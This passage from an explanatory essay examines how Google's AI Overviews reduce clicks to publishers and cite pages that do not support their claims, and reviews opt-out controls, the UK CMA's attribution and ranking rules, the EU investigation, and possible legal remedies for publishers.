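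Lost clicks and unsupported claims are separate problems, and fixing one might not fix the other. Even if the cited pages supported every claim about the Aldmere lighthouse, a reader who wanted the opening year wouldn't need to visit the history society's page. Readers who learned that the links were reliable might click even less. Google could also increase clicks by making the links larger, but the unsupported claims would remain and more readers would discover them.

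However, the two problems make each other worse. Google offers publishers visibility in return for their content, and a publisher that loses a visit may still benefit if readers see its name beside good information. It loses that benefit too if the information is not its own or its name is missing. Low traffic also hides the mistakes. The history society's page is the best correction to the story about the quarrel, but only for readers who open it. The society may never learn what Google attributed to it.

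Xu and colleagues warn of a longer-term loop in which publishers lose income and produce less, Google relies more on social media posts, and overviews become less faithful to their sources. The early steps are plausible, but their data give little support for the last one, because the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with how often those sources supported its claims. If there were fewer good publishers, overviews would more likely repeat poorer information that their sources do support.

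### What a publisher can control

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by using instructions that also harmed its ordinary search results. These were "noindex", which removes a page from Google altogether, and "nosnippet", which removes the preview text below its link. A separate setting, Google-Extended, lets publishers withhold content from Gemini without affecting their place in Search, but AI Overviews can still use the pages.

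Grossman and colleagues found that overviews were significantly less likely to cite websites that had blocked Google's AI crawler. The reason is unclear. Google's system may use the block as a signal when selecting sources, or the websites that block the crawler, many of them established publishers, may differ from others in ways that affect selection. Either way, a publisher that blocks the crawler to protect its work from Gemini may have fewer links in overviews.

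The United Kingdom has gone furthest in changing this. On 3 June 2026, its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed binding rules on Google's use of publishers' content. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let any website withhold its content from AI Overviews, and from the training of Google's AI models, without losing its place in the ordinary results. It also bars Google from getting around a refusal by obtaining the same content elsewhere. This ban might help a publisher in *USA Today*'s position, though it is less clear whether it covers an article that Yahoo News republishes with permission.

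The main duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages. Until then, the rules guarantee control only down to the level of a directory, such as a newspaper's sports section. Google had begun to introduce parts of the new controls by August, according to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The rules cover what people in the UK see, wherever the publisher is based, but *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

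Opting out protects a publisher from false credit, because Google can no longer use its page as a source, but it does much less for traffic. If the history society withdraws, Google can write the same overview from other pages. The society then loses its link, and the overview still appears above its ordinary search result. Agarwal and Sen make this objection to opt-outs in general. Publishers would gain if enough of them withdrew that Google could no longer answer the question, but no publisher can bring that about alone. The CMA expects the option to strengthen publishers' bargaining position when they negotiate payment from Google. That is more likely to help a national newspaper than a history society.

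### The UK duty to attribute accurately

The same rules are the first to address citations directly. Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach that content. Google may also consider user experience, page design and the diversity of sources.

Google opposed this duty. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, the company argued that it already had good reason to attribute content well. It also objected to draft guidance about crediting sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it was hard to determine which sources had done so, and that the guidance could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links.

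The regulator kept the duty but removed that phrase from its guidance, accepting that the phrase was ambiguous and technically hard to apply. Google's objection was reasonable, since even researchers who run their own models struggle to tell which page produced a sentence. But the phrase was the part of the draft that dealt most directly with missing credit. Without it, the newspaper that reported the keeper's departure has a weaker case for a link.

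Several publishers wanted Google to disclose more about accuracy, and the draft guidance had referred to factuality metrics. The CMA dropped these as well. It reasoned that figures from Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage and give publishers little basis for comparing it with rivals. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than similar services. That comparison matters less to publishers than the CMA's reasoning implies. Almost every website depends on Google for visitors, so a publisher deciding whether to opt out needs to know how often Google misreports its pages, even if other companies do so more often. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, but the rules set no target for how many claims the linked pages should support.

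A publisher that finds a false attribution has few remedies. Some publishers asked for a formal complaints process, but the regulator judged this too burdensome for an index of several billion websites. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on overviews and to the publisher's right to withdraw the affected page. According to the August summary, Google must at least explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution.

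The publisher has to notice the mistake first. Google must tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI features and how often people click on it, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined. The history society could therefore learn that 5,000 people saw its link and 40 clicked, but not that the link appeared beside a story about a quarrel. A report listing the sentences Google attached to each page would be more useful, and would let publishers do much of the checking that Oumi tried to automate.

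Another UK requirement, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. It may help a publisher that suspects Google of unfairly passing over its pages, but it does not cover how an overview represents a page's content.

### The European Union and the courts

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses the content in AI Overviews without paying publishers fairly, and without letting them refuse unless they give up their place in Search. The UK regulator was still following the case in June 2026. The new opt-out may partly address the complaint about refusal, but not the one about payment. Google could satisfy the Commission on both and still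 cite publishers' content for claims it doesn't support.

Xu and colleagues write that US courts have acknowledged the harm to publishers in ongoing antitrust proceedings. Publishers could also turn to copyright law, under which courts may consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen suggest that their experiment could help answer that question, though it cannot show whether an overview copies too much of a page or whether the use is legally fair.

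Copyright and competition law are poorly suited to complaints about false credit. The history society objects that Google linked its name to words the society never wrote, so there is no copying to complain of. If the society has a remedy, it is more likely to be under defamation or false endorsement law, and it might have to show that readers took the link to mean that the society had told the story. Google could reply that a link only suggests further reading, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own description of the links as supporting the information in the overview.

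One proposal is for Google to pay publishers each time an overview cites them. Agarwal and Sen consider this a possible intermediate remedy, though it would not replace the subscribers and regular readers that visits can bring. Citations would still need to be accurate, because Google would pay whichever publisher it linked. In the lighthouse example, it would pay the history society for a story the society never told and pay nothing to the newspaper that reported the keeper's departure.
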